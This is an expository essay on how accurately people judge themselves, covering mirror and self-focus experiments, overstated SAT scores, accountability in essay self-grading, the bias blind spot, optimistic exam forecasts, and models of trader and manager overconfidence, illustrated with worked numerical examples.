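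In *Overestimation Bias in Self-reported SAT Scores*, 650 college students overstated their scores by 25 points on average. About 51% reported the right score, 39% reported too high a score and 10% too low. If those who overstated and those who understated were wrong by similar amounts, their errors averaged about 86 points. Low scorers overstated more than high scorers, who have less room to exaggerate before reaching the top of the scale. This difference may be why the mirror helped low scorers most in 1977.

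Some of these errors could be innocent, but vague memory explains little of the average error. A student who only vaguely remembers her score might report something between the true figure and a typical one, as Moore and Healy's quiz takers seem to have done. If a typical score is 1100 and students move a fifth of the way towards it, a student who scored 900 would report 940 and one who scored 1300 would report 1260, so the errors would roughly cancel out. But about four students overstated their scores for every one who understated them. Some students probably exaggerated knowingly, and others may have sincerely remembered the better of two attempts.

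To make self-reports more accurate, a mirror would only have to make a student who exaggerates her score more honest, but it would have to improve the memory of a student who has forgotten hers.

### Honesty without insight

Paul Silvia (Duval's co-author) and Guido Gendolla argued in 2001 that the evidence that self-focus improves self-knowledge was much weaker than psychologists had assumed. One of their objections was that a mirror may make people more honest without giving them more insight. The theory of self-focus predicts this, because self-focused people try to meet their standards, and most people's standards include telling the truth. A mirror could lead a student to report her real SAT score without teaching her anything about herself, just as it led Batson's participants to divide tasks fairly.

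This seems the better explanation of the SAT result, though the experiment can't rule out improved memory. A stronger test would ask people about something they don't yet know and give them a reason not to lie. Moore and Healy's quizzes would do both, because they rewarded honest estimates of scores that students had not yet seen. If students facing a mirror still made better estimates, a greater wish to be honest would probably not be the reason.

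Most studies of self-focus and accuracy also lacked an independent criterion, a measure of the truth apart from what the person says. Scheier and Carver's participants, for example, reported more elation or depression in front of a mirror. They may have noticed feelings that participants without a mirror overlooked, or the mirror may have made the feelings stronger. Only the first would be a gain in self-knowledge, and we can't tell from the reports alone which happened.

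### What a correlation can hide

Even when researchers have a criterion to check self-reports against, they have often relied on correlations between the two across people. In another experiment, Pryor and colleagues asked students how sociable they were and later observed how they behaved with a stranger. The students' descriptions predicted their behaviour better when written in front of a mirror.

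Silvia and Gendolla pointed out that a correlation like this shows only that people who give themselves higher ratings also tend to behave more sociably. It doesn't show that any one person's rating is accurate, because everyone could greatly overrate themselves. The invented SAT scores below are an extreme case.

| Student | True score | Reported without a mirror | Reported with a mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
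| A | 900 | 1100 | 1100 |
| B | 1000 | 1000 | 1200 |
| C | 1100 | 1100 | 1300 |
| D | 1200 | 1200 | 1400 |

Without the mirror, three of the four students report their scores exactly, the average error is 50 points, and the correlation between true and reported scores is 0.63. With the mirror, all four exaggerate by 200 points and the correlation is 1. The mirror therefore improves the reports by the usual measure of validity, which is the correlation, even though three of the reports become less accurate and none becomes more accurate.

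Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. The 650 students' reported scores correlated highly with their true scores (0.82), yet nearly half of the students reported the wrong score, and most of those erred in their own favour. An admissions researcher could still use such reports to rank students, but a student judging whether she is good enough for a particular college needs her own score to be right.

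A rating of 6 on a sociability questionnaire doesn't correspond to any particular amount of conversation, so Pryor and colleagues could compare how people ranked but not say who had overestimated their own sociability. To call an individual's self-judgement accurate, a researcher needs an independent measure of the same quality on the same scale. A long series of judgements by one person can show how well calibrated she is, but not whether any one of them was accurate.

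The correlation between self-reports and behaviour can also rise because people change their behaviour to fit what they said. According to Wilson and Dunn's (2004) review, *Self-Knowledge*, Silvia and Gendolla hold that self-focus makes people more motivated to act consistently with their attitudes, but not necessarily more aware of their feelings. For example, a student who writes in front of a mirror that she is outgoing may later make an effort to talk to a stranger, partly because of what she wrote, and her behaviour would then match her description.

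This can't explain the SAT result, since nobody can change an old score to match a new report. But the students could have already known their SAT scores, so honesty is enough to explain the improvement. They were less likely to know exactly how sociable they were, but they could still have changed their behaviour to match their reports. Neither experiment is therefore good evidence that a mirror gives people new knowledge about themselves. Wilson and Dunn report both the older view and Silvia and Gendolla's without choosing between them.

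Part of the confusion comes from people using "self-awareness" to mean three different things: attention to oneself, accurate self-knowledge, and knowing that one is prone to bias. A person can have either of the first two without the other, and the third guarantees neither. For example, a pianist can have read that most musicians overrate themselves and still be sure that she is an exception.

### An excuse that was always false

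In 1984 Gibbons and Gaeddert gave people a placebo, which offered them an excuse for performing badly. Self-focused participants used this excuse less. The accuracy of the participants' reports can be partly checked, because a placebo contains no active drug, so anyone who says the drug hurt their performance is wrong about its chemical effect.

Self-focus may have helped people notice that the pill had done nothing. A person who pays attention to her heartbeat and hands may find none of the symptoms she expected. Sedikides (1992) counts the experiment among those in which self-focused people scrutinised the physical side of themselves, which fits this interpretation.

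But people could also refuse the excuse because making excuses falls short of their standards. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a drug that impairs performance and others a placebo. If self-focus gives people insight, it should make them blame the real drug more and the placebo less. If it only makes them unwilling to make excuses, they should blame both less.

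People can also reject one false cause without finding the true one. A participant may correctly decide that the pill is harmless and then wrongly conclude that she is stupid. The result is still a useful exception to the finding that self-focused people blame something else when they see little chance to improve. It shows that they don't accept every available excuse.

### What introspection can reach

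A more basic reason to doubt that self-focus improves self-knowledge is that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Sometimes people don't realise that a stimulus affected their response, and sometimes they don't notice the stimulus or the response at all.

In an example from Wilson and Dunn, joggers who have just finished a long run describe a hill as steeper than they otherwise would, but they can still adjust a tilting board to match its slope accurately. Their fatigue changes what they say about the hill without affecting the process that guides their hands. Concentrating harder on the hill, or on themselves, wouldn't give them access to that process.

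On this view, people who look for the causes of their judgements have to infer them, and they infer from whatever comes to mind. Sedikides describes research showing that highly self-focused people examine whichever part of themselves comes to mind most easily at the time. A pianist in front of a mirror may think about her faults if she has just read a cruel review, or about her talent if she has just heard applause. She is attending to herself in both cases, but may be examining a poor sample of the evidence.

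Some experiments suggest that looking inward can reduce accuracy. Wilson and Dunn review studies in which people who analysed the reasons for their feelings became worse at predicting their own behaviour, and their evaluations of a product agreed less with those of experts. Sports fans who analysed their reasons also predicted the results of basketball games less accurately. Wilson and Dunn propose that people can't see all of their real reasons, so they come up with plausible ones and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply.

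These studies have an advantage over most of the research on mirrors, because predictions can be checked against the result of a basketball game. However, explaining one's reasons is a more specific activity than being self-focused, and predicting a game isn't a judgement about oneself. The studies are good evidence that more introspection isn't always better, but only indirect evidence about the effects of mirrors.

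Imagining a coming situation also seems to have made self-reports more accurate. In a 1999 study by Schultheiss and Brunstein, some participants listened to a detailed description of a situation, such as a competitive video game, and imagined how they would feel in it. The motives they then reported agreed closely with their implicit motives, which psychologists infer from the stories people tell about photographs. Without the exercise, the two measures were unrelated. Wilson and Dunn suggest that imagining the situation lets people sample the feelings it would produce. However, the storytelling scores are a weak criterion for accuracy because they are much more open to dispute than SAT scores.

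In 2007 Sedikides, Robert Horton and Aiden Gregg reported that asking people to explain why they might or might not have certain personality traits made them describe themselves less favourably. The effect depended on writing the explanations down, on explaining rather than describing, and on thinking about oneself rather than somebody else. Their evidence suggested that the exercise worked by making people less certain about themselves.

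When people rate themselves lower after writing down reasons, they may be correcting an overestimate, or the reasons may have misled them. Suppose two people each rate their own kindness at 8 out of 10, when the accurate rating would be 6 for one and 9 for the other. If writing down reasons makes both less certain and both drop to 7, the first becomes more accurate and the second less so. Without an independent measure of kindness, a researcher couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

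### Grading one's own essay

The same difficulty affects a series of experiments in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002), which defines accountability as expecting to explain, justify and defend one's self-evaluation to someone else. Students at the University of North Carolina wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then gave themselves letter grades for clarity, style, transitions, logic and persuasiveness.

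In the first experiment, with 77 students, the researchers told some students before they graded themselves that they would have to defend every grade in a ten-minute conversation with a doctoral student who had won prizes for writing and teaching. This doctoral student was fictional. The other students expected their grades to stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 (F) to 9 (A), students who expected the conversation gave themselves 6.31 on average, and the others gave themselves 6.82. The difference was barely statistically significant.

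In a second experiment, with 82 students, the gap was much larger. On a longer scale, with 11 steps from F to A, students who had to justify their grades gave themselves an average of 7.71, while those who didn't gave themselves 9.43. If F counts as 1, the first average is a little under a B and the second is between a B+ and an A−. This time all the students knew that Chris would read their essays, so having a specific reader couldn't explain the difference. Students also graded themselves lower when Chris was a prize-winning doctoral student than when Chris was a high school student, but having to justify the grades lowered them with both readers.

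Being identifiable also mattered. In the third experiment, with 150 students, those who would have to defend their grades under their own name averaged 7.21. Those who would defend them anonymously and in writing averaged 7.94, not reliably different from the 8.27 of students who didn't have to defend them at all. The comparison is imperfect because 21 of the 49 anonymous students who answered a question about whether they had to justify anything didn't think they did. Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found a difference between the groups.

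#### Did attention to weaknesses lower the grades?

Sedikides and colleagues explain the effect partly through self-focus. People who expect an evaluation worry about it, turn their attention to themselves, notice where they fall short of their standards and mark themselves down. The fourth experiment, with 115 students, was meant to test this explanation. The researchers described Chris either as very judgemental, someone who would examine "every single thought that you expressed", or as a relaxed reader who would form no impression. These were the average grades:

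| | Judgemental reader | Relaxed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Had to justify their grades | 6.37 | 7.78 |
| Did not have to justify them | 8.08 | About 7.5 |

The last figure is an estimate from the published overall averages. After grading, students also rated how much they were thinking about their weaknesses as writers, from 1 to 7. Those with the judgemental reader averaged 4.47, and those with the relaxed reader averaged 3.65.

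These results show that expecting a harsh reader makes people think about their faults. They are weak evidence that thinking about faults lowered the grades, because students answered the question about weaknesses after they had graded themselves. Giving themselves a low grade could have made them think about their weaknesses. Sedikides and colleagues did not report a formal test of whether thinking about faults accounted for the lower grades.

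The average grades also fit poorly with the idea that attention to weaknesses directly lowers self-estimates. The judgemental reader seems to have drawn attention to weaknesses whether or not students had to justify their grades, since the researchers found no reliable interaction. Both groups should therefore have graded themselves lower with that reader, but only the students who had to justify their grades did. The others, if anything, gave themselves about half a point more with the judgemental reader than with the relaxed one.

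Sedikides and colleagues describe attention to weaknesses as one of several mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that a modest grade is easier to defend. A student who gives herself an A has to persuade an expert that her essay is excellent, whereas one who gives herself a B− only has to agree with most of the expert's criticisms. A student could therefore choose a B− while privately believing she deserves an A. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in what students thought from a change in what they were willing to claim.

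#### Was the lower grade the right one?

Nobody else graded the essays, so we can't tell whether the lower self-grades were more accurate. "Self-enhancement" in these experiments means only that one group rated itself higher than another. Even if students usually overrate their essays, pressure that lowers everyone's self-grade would make some grades more accurate and others less accurate.

Suppose two students each give their own essay an 8, but an expert would give one essay a 6 and the other a 9. Having to justify the grades makes both students lower them to 6.5. The first student's grade goes from 2 points too high to half a point too high, while the second's goes from 1 point too low to 2.5 points too low. The average error, ignoring direction, is 1.5 points both before and after.

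Independent graders could easily have settled this. They would also have shown whether students who had to justify their grades became better at telling a good essay from a bad one. If every student had simply lowered their grade by the same amount, there would be no such improvement. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies accountability, has argued that people who must answer to an audience with unknown views think of possible objections in advance, which he calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If the students did this, those with weak essays should have found more objections and lowered their grades the most.

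Timing may also matter. The students learned about the conversation before they graded. Sedikides and colleagues suggest that people who learn of it only afterwards may defend the grade they have already given. A surgeon who must explain her rating of an operation might be more careful if she knows this before rating it. This is an inference from a study of students with a one-page essay and a fictional reader who had no power over them.

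### Knowing about a bias

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) tested whether telling people about a bias helps them judge themselves more accurately. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Averaged across the traits, 79 rated themselves better than their peers.

The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average on good qualities. They had to say how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79, only 24% said these measures would be less favourable than their own ratings. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

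Some of these students were probably right. If about half of the 91 were really better than the typical student, up to 46 of the 79 could have been correct. But 60 of the 79 stood by their ratings or wanted to raise them, so at least 14 of those 60 were wrong to think they were better than typical. A student who knew only that 79 people had made the claim should have put her chance of being right at no more than 58%. She could still make the claim, but she had good reason to be less sure of it.

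The question was also stricter than asking whether a student was above average. A student who was slightly more dependable than her peers but rated herself far above them should have expected a lower objective score. Pronin and colleagues had no objective measure of dependability or selfishness, so they could not tell how many students were in this position.

#### Seeing the bias in somebody else

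Another experiment tested self-serving bias directly. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, matching 18 photographs with 18 descriptions. Pronin and colleagues told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had scored at the 80th percentile, and told the other that they had scored at the 30th. In 15 pairs, the student given the high score considered the test more valid than their partner did, and the researchers analysed only these pairs. On a seven-point scale of validity, the high scorers gave the test an average rating of 4.53 and the low scorers 2.13.

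The students then read a description of people's tendency to think well of tests they do well on. They saw their own and their partner's scores and ratings of the test, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. On average, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. A second question, about whether the opinions reflected a "self-protective" tendency, produced a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

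Most of the difference came from the successful students, who rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. The unsuccessful students saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners. This may be because complaining about a test after failing it looks more like an excuse than praising a test after passing it. The unsuccessful students' ratings were also further from the middle of the scale, so they may have looked more extreme.

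Partners always had opposite results, so it is hard to say whether people see bias in others generally or only in those who disagree with them. Pronin and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that suspicions of bias often come from disagreement, because people assume their own view simply reflects the facts and need to explain why somebody else sees things differently.

#### Why people miss their own bias

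Drawing on Nisbett and Wilson, Pronin and colleagues argue that the bias blind spot arises because people can't observe the processes that bias their judgements. They look inward, find no sign of bias and conclude that there was none. Surveys offer some support for this explanation. Thirty students rated themselves less prone than their classmates to eight biases, at 5.05 against 5.85 on a nine-point scale. They did not rate themselves less prone to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, all of which eventually become obvious.

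In a survey of 76 airport travellers, people claimed to be less biased than other travellers by about half a point when a bias was hard to notice in oneself, and hardly at all when it was easy to notice. But the biases that are hard to notice also tended to be more embarrassing. Across 16 biases, people's denial of a bias correlated more strongly with how badly it reflected on a person (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42). Pride therefore explains the survey results at least as well as difficulty noticing one's own biases does. Pronin and colleagues believe both play a part but say they could not separate them.

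None of these studies varied self-focus, but testing students in front of a mirror could help to separate the explanations. If the students privately knew that they had flattered themselves, those who read about the bias in front of a mirror should admit to it more often, as Pryor's students admitted to low SAT scores. If they sincerely looked for bias and found none, they should admit to it no more often with a mirror, and they might look harder and become even more confident that they had been fair.

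## Counting future improvement in the present self-rating

In the Duvals' theory, expecting to improve makes self-focused people more willing to take the blame for a failure. The same expectation can make people overrate themselves if they count the improvement before it happens. A pianist who plans to practise all spring may rate her playing in March at the level she hopes to reach by June.

People seem to count future improvement more when rating themselves than when rating others. Williams and Gilovich (2008), in *Conceptions of the self and others across time*, found that participants saw the future as a larger part of themselves than of another person. Participants also believed that other people couldn't understand them without knowing what they were striving for, but thought it less important to know this about others.

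But thinking about the future doesn't always raise people's opinion of their present selves. In the same set of studies, people believed that they were further from their ideal selves than others were from theirs. In *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence* (Sanna, 1999), students who were asked a month before an exam to imagine how things could be better felt no more confident than students did on the day of the exam. The pianist thinks more highly of herself if she treats her June playing as a forecast, but using it as a standard makes her notice the gap between it and how she plays now.

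### Best scores and average scores

In *The better-than-my-average effect*, Williams and Gilovich (2012) tested whether people judge themselves by their best performances and others by their average ones. In the first two studies, participants were more likely to think that their own most attractive photographs showed how they typically look than to think the same of other people's.

In another study, participants estimated where they and an acquaintance stood on various traits, and gave the highest and lowest standing possible for each. They placed themselves at the highest standing they had said was possible, but placed the acquaintance midway between the highest and lowest. Someone who thinks that she and an acquaintance could each be anywhere from the 50th to the 80th percentile for patience would put herself at the 80th and the acquaintance at the 65th.

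In the last study, students' predictions of their own final exam score depended most on their highest score so far, whereas their predictions for another student depended most on that student's average. These results show which past scores the predictions followed, but not how wrong the predictions were.

How well a student's highest score predicts her next one depends on why her scores differ. Suppose her ability stays at 70 and her scores vary around it by luck, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of four scores will be about 78 on average, and the best of ten about 82, so if she goes by her best score, her forecast gets worse as she takes more exams. But a student who has scored 61, 67, 73 and then 79 also averages 70, and she has good reason to expect more than 70 next time because her scores have been rising.

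### Aspirations and past results

Unlike a best score, an aspiration may be something the student has never achieved. *Unskilled and optimistic* cites 2012 work by Erik Helzer and David Dunning as evidence that people's forecasts about themselves usually depend more on what they hope to achieve than on their record.

Helzer and Dunning had participants predict their score on an upcoming exam in one study and their performance on a laboratory task in another. A peer also made a prediction for each participant. Participants gave more weight than their peers did to the result they were aiming for and less to what they had achieved before. The peers' predictions were less optimistic and therefore more accurate.

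The same people considered past behaviour the better guide when predicting somebody else, but thought their own aspirations would be more useful to somebody predicting them. This is hard to defend as a careful use of evidence, because if aspirations are informative, people should want to know other people's aspirations too.

A simple formula shows how much the weighting can matter:

forecast = *w* × aspiration + (1 − *w*) × past average

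Suppose a student has averaged 70, hopes for 90 and then scores 74.

| Weight on the aspiration (*w*) | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 72 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 82 | +8 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that an aspiration can be useful evidence and still get too much weight. A peer who gives it a weight of 0.1 does better than one who ignores it, and much better than the student does if she gives it 0.6.

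One exam can't show which weight is right, since a score of 82 would have made 0.6 correct. A researcher would have to compare the gains many students hoped to make over their past averages with their actual gains. If students who aimed 20 points higher gained 4 points on average, the right weight for them would be about 0.2.

Under the formula, peers can also be more accurate without being better at telling who will do well. Suppose every student in a class aims 20 points above her own past average. With a weight of 0.6, each student predicts her past average plus 12, while a peer using 0.1 predicts the same average plus 2. Both sets of forecasts rank the students identically and correlate equally with the results, but the students' own forecasts are 10 points higher. Helzer and Dunning describe a similar pattern, in which self-predictions and peer predictions correlate equally with outcomes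 but peers avoid much of the excess optimism.

Peers' predictions of a person's behaviour can correlate with it almost as well as the person's own predictions do, even when the peers know very little about them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which peers got five pieces of information about someone's view of a coming election. The peers' predictions of that person's voting correlated with actual voting at 0.48, compared with 0.51 for people predicting their own. Peers begin to predict better than the person does when they know the person well and the behaviour matters to that person.

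### Why confidence falls as the test approaches

A student's forecast also depends on when she makes it. In a 1996 study by James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez, students predicted the same exam score four times. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006) reports that several weeks before the exam, the students predicted higher scores than they got. They were more realistic just after taking it, and again less than an hour before getting their results. As the professor called out names and returned the papers, they predicted lower scores than they had got.

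Other researchers have found similar declines. Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec reported one for laboratory tasks in 1993, and in Sanna's first study, students' confidence about a midterm exam fell between the first day of class and the day of the exam, three and a half weeks later. *My fair future self* also reports that people make more positive and more confident predictions about themselves when the event is further away.

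Carroll and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation. One is that people get new information. A month before an exam, a student can still plan to read every chapter, and people usually plan to succeed. By the day of the exam, she knows how many chapters she has read. On this account, early optimism is reasonable given what she knows at the time, although a student who has abandoned the same plan before every previous exam should take that into account.

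The other explanation is that people brace themselves, lowering their expectations so that bad news will disappoint them less. The University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996) found that university seniors lowered their starting salary forecasts as graduation approached, but only if they were looking for jobs. Students in earlier years did not lower theirs. The job-seeking seniors had probably learned what employers were paying, but they were also the ones who could soon be disappointed, so the result fits both explanations.

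Bracing better explains why students lowered their forecasts again as the professor returned the exams, because they had learned nothing new about their answers. Carroll and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers invented a serious medical condition and told all participants that 20% of students test positive for it. Only those who expected to be tested put their own chance reliably above 20%, and their estimates rose as time passed.

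#### The coffee experiment

Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005), in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, asked whether people lower their forecasts because they take their anxiety as a sign that they did badly. Students drank decaffeinated coffee and took a 40-item verbal reasoning test. The experimenter then told some of them that they would get their scores during the session, and left the others expecting to wait three days. Some students heard that the coffee was decaffeinated, while others heard that it was highly caffeinated and might make them tremble or feel anxious, which gave them another explanation for any nerves.

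The students then predicted their scores. The table shows how far the predictions of the 101 students in the analysis exceeded their real scores, which averaged 25.3.

| | Results in three days | Results immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Told the coffee was decaffeinated | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| Told the coffee was highly caffeinated | +2.5 | +2.4 |

Expecting immediate results removed the overestimation among students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated, but it made almost no difference among those who could blame the coffee for their nerves.

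The evidence that anxiety caused this is weaker than it looks in the table. The fall was 3.5 items in the first row and 0.1 in the second, but the difference between these falls has a standard error of about two items, so it could be due to chance. Students who expected immediate results also reported no more anxiety than those who expected to wait. Among those told the truth about the coffee, the averages were 18.0 and 18.3 on a scale from 10 to 40. If approaching results lower forecasts by making people anxious, the students who expected immediate results should have been more anxious. Shepperd and colleagues also asked other students why they had lowered a forecast just before getting an exam back. Of the 96 who gave usable answers, 37% said it was to avoid disappointment, 26% mentioned anxiety or insecurity, and 11% said they had learned something new.

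Students in this experiment had already finished the test, so studying could no longer change their scores, yet those who expected to wait still overestimated by three items. Because students were randomly assigned to wait or not, an unexpectedly hard test can't explain why only one group overestimated. People who make an estimate long before feedback may be too optimistic partly because they expect to improve and partly because they won't soon be proved wrong.

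A lower forecast also doesn't necessarily mean that people know themselves better. If the errors in the coffee experiment followed a bell curve, the forecasts of students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated were off by about 4.2 items on average when they expected to wait for their results and about 3.7 when they expected them immediately. Expecting immediate results removed the group's average overestimation but made individual forecasts only slightly more accurate. In the 1996 exam study, the last forecasts were too low on average.

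*The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations*, a study of 625 students awaiting exam grades, found that their expectations tended to drift downward. This drift softened the first emotional effect of a disappointing grade, but it also made students learn less from the gap between the grade and what they had expected. A researcher who wants to know how well a student can judge her own work should probably ask her soon after the exam, before the results are imminent, and keep that answer even if she later wants to lower it.

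### Is it a bias at all?

Some people may rate themselves highly because they take the question to include future improvement. A pianist who answers "How good are you?" by describing what she could play after a month of practice is not clearly wrong, because it is unclear whether the question covers potential. Her rating is misleading only if the listener takes it to describe how she would play today. A forecast of a test score is easier to judge, since a student who predicts 82 and gets 74 was 8 points too high whatever she had in mind.

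A student may also have good reasons to expect better results than her record suggests. She may have been ill during earlier exams, or have just found a good tutor. A peer who looks only at her average will miss this, so telling everyone to ignore their potential would be a mistake. But almost anyone can think of a reason why next time will be different, and it is useful evidence only if people who have that reason do improve.

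UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of people who believed they deserved a higher rating than they had. A year later, at least 90% of the overconfident ones had still not reached the rating they thought they deserved. Some may have improved a good deal, since a person who expected to gain 100 points and gained 80 would still count as falling short. But if the higher ratings had been sound estimates of what people would achieve within a year, far more than 10% should have reached them.

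Another defence is that optimism may improve performance. Suppose that predicting 82 instead of 72 makes the student work harder and raises her score from 70 to 74. The higher forecast has helped her, but it is still 8 points too high. It could also lower her score if she decides that someone heading for 82 needn't revise so much. To test whether optimism helps, an experimenter would have to raise the forecasts of randomly chosen students, because students who predict high scores may simply be better prepared.

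The student may not need the high forecast to get the benefit. She can aim for 90 and work towards it while predicting 72. Carroll and colleagues describe defensive pessimists, capable people who predict a bad result and then work hard to prevent it. At least some people, then, can work hard without expecting to succeed.

Optimism may also feel less pleasant than people think. *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) found that, among students with the same actual exam scores, those who had predicted higher scores felt no better than the others just before getting their results, and felt worse afterwards.

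### Accepting blame and still expecting too much

Hope of improvement can make people accept blame for a failure and also overestimate themselves. These effects are compatible because a student can be right about why she failed and still overestimate how good she is or how well she will do.

Suppose the student who scored 74 had predicted 82 and regards the result as a failure. She thinks she can do better next time, so she readily admits that she started revising too late. If her earlier average of 70 came from three exams, her average is now 71. She still hopes for 90, and if she gives that hope the same weight of 0.6, she will predict 82.4 for the next exam, slightly more than last time, even though she has accepted the blame.

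Accepting the blame could even help keep her forecast high. If she scored 74 because she revised too late, she can treat the score as a sign of poor preparation rather than her ability, and expect a higher score once she prepares properly. That is sensible if she does start earlier next time. If she has given the same explanation after every exam, late revision is part of her normal performance, and she should allow for it in her forecast.

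The claim that both effects occur in the same people is an inference. Duval and Silvia varied self-focus and measured blame, while the forecasting studies measured or varied what people predicted without varying self-focus. A mirror could raise or lower the student's forecast. It might remind her of the 90 she is aiming for and lead her to give it more weight, or make her notice how far below 90 her past scores have been and lead her to predict a lower score.

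## Forecasters and managers explaining their successes and failures

A student who blames a poor exam on late revision may learn too little from the failure and keep her forecast too high. People can also become overconfident by learning too much from their successes. Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean's *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001) shows how this might happen, using a mathematical model of a trader who tries to find out how good she is from her results.

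### A trader who takes too much credit

In each period of the model, the trader gets a private signal about the dividend a company will pay. The signal is either exactly right or pure noise. She can't tell which when she trades, but she finds out when the company announces the dividend. Her ability, the probability that her signal is right, is either high (*H*) or low (*L*) and never changes.

After each result she revises the odds that her ability is high, meaning the probability that it is high divided by the probability that it is low:

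odds after a hit = old odds × γ × *H*/*L*

odds after a miss = old odds × (1 − *H*)/(1 − *L*)

If γ is 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If γ is greater than 1, she takes too much credit for her hits but still treats her misses correctly.

In an example with invented numbers, a trader with high ability is right 70% of the time and one with low ability is right 50% of the time. A trader who starts out thinking the two are equally likely then has five hits and five misses. Each hit multiplies the odds of high ability by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each miss multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. An unbiased trader ends with odds of 1.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or 0.42, which is a 29% chance of high ability. A trader who counts each hit twice (γ = 1.4) ends with odds of 1.4¹⁰ × 0.6⁵, or 2.25, which is a 69% chance.

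Both traders know they were right five times out of ten, the number expected from guessing. But the fair learner gives herself a 56% chance of being right next time, while the biased one gives herself 64%.

The table shows what happens if the trader goes on being right half the time.

| Trades so far | Fair learner (γ = 1) | Mild bias (γ = 1.1) | Counts each hit twice (γ = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
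| 2 | 46% | 48% | 54% |
| 10 | 29% | 40% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 12% | 98% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 2% | Over 99.9% |

The mildly biased trader is about 2 percentage points above the fair learner after two trades, 11 points above after ten and after fifty, and 2 points above after a hundred. This resembles Gervais and Odean's main result, that traders' overconfidence tends to rise early in their careers and then fall as they learn their ability. But a trader whose bias is strong enough never learns it. With these numbers, a guesser with γ above about 1.19 becomes steadily more certain that she is talented.

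In the model, overconfident traders trade too aggressively, which increases trading volume and lowers their expected profits. A trader needs some success before she can take too much credit for it, so successful traders may be especially overconfident even though overconfidence did not make them successful.

Gervais and Odean assumed that traders have a self-serving bias and derived its effects, so their model can't show that real traders have it. They did choose the better-supported half of the bias, taking credit for success.

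People who take credit for a result don't necessarily give it too much weight when estimating their ability. The students in Mayer and colleagues' study made more excuses for bad results than for good ones, yet gave the bad ones about twice as much weight. A trader who counted each *miss* twice would think, after her first ten trades, that she had only a 3% chance of having high ability. The students were judging a skill they had probably never thought about, such as guessing the weight of an animal, while a trader has chosen a career that depends on her skill. That may explain the difference, but it also means that the laboratory evidence may not apply to traders.

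### What counts as the record

The trader in the model remembers every result. Real people may also become overconfident because they leave out some of their failures.

Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that investors judge their ability by their gains and losses on shares they have sold, and ignore how their whole portfolio has done. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit called the disposition effect, so judging themselves this way would make them overconfident. Gödker and colleagues report support for their account from surveys and trading records of Dutch private investors, and from an experiment designed to test whether the disposition effect causes overconfidence.

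Suppose an investor holds ten shares, of which five have risen and five have fallen by the same amount. She sells four of the risers and one of the fallers. With the same abilities and starting odds as before, a fair learner who counted all ten shares would again put her chance of high ability at 29%. If she counts only the five she sold, she gets 70%, nearly the same as the trader who counted each hit twice. Her mistake is treating the shares she sold as a fair sample of the shares she chose, not making excuses or giving any result too much weight.

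Gödker and colleagues also find a role for self-serving memory. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied this in managers who repeatedly competed in a quarterly tournament and learned their rank each time. Managers could gain or lose a substantial amount relative to their base salary depending on which fifth of the ranking they finished in. They still predicted better results than they got, and they remembered their past results as better than they were. Those with more flattering memories tended to make more overconfident predictions.

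This is unusually good evidence about working managers, because the company's records show both how they had done and how they did next. It is less clear which error came first. A manager who has forgotten a bad quarter may expect too much of the next one, but a manager who thinks she is excellent may also guess that she did well in a quarter she barely remembers.

### Overconfidence after a run of success

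If the model is right, professionals who have recently done well should be more overconfident, and those with long experience should be less so. *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* found both patterns among 105 forecasters in Germany. They predicted exchange rates every month for several years, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's self-rating with their actual performance, both relative to the same peers. On average, the forecasters overrated themselves only moderately, and many underrated themselves.

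A forecaster who learns without bias could also show some of this pattern. She may rate herself by the past year, which she remembers best, though its results depend partly on luck. If researchers compare her rating with her record over many years, she will seem overconfident after a lucky year and underconfident after an unlucky one. Overconfidence may also appear to decline with experience because overconfident forecasters lose their jobs before they become experienced. A study that followed the same forecasters from the start of their careers could distinguish these explanations from the learning that Gervais and Odean describe.

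*Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts* tested for the same pattern in company managers, who often publish forecasts of their firm's earnings. Managers who had forecast accurately in the previous four quarters were less accurate afterwards. Their later forecasts were also more precise and further from what financial analysts expected.

Luck alone would explain some fall in accuracy, because some of the managers who are accurate four times running will have been lucky. But luck running out would only bring these managers back towards the average, so if they became less accurate than other managers, something else must have changed. Luck also doesn't explain why they became more precise. A manager who discovers she is skilled has good reason to give a narrower range, say $1.00 to $1.04 a share instead of $0.95 to $1.09, but only if the narrower range contains the true figure as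 often as she implies. Becoming more precise and less accurate at the same time is a sign of overprecision.

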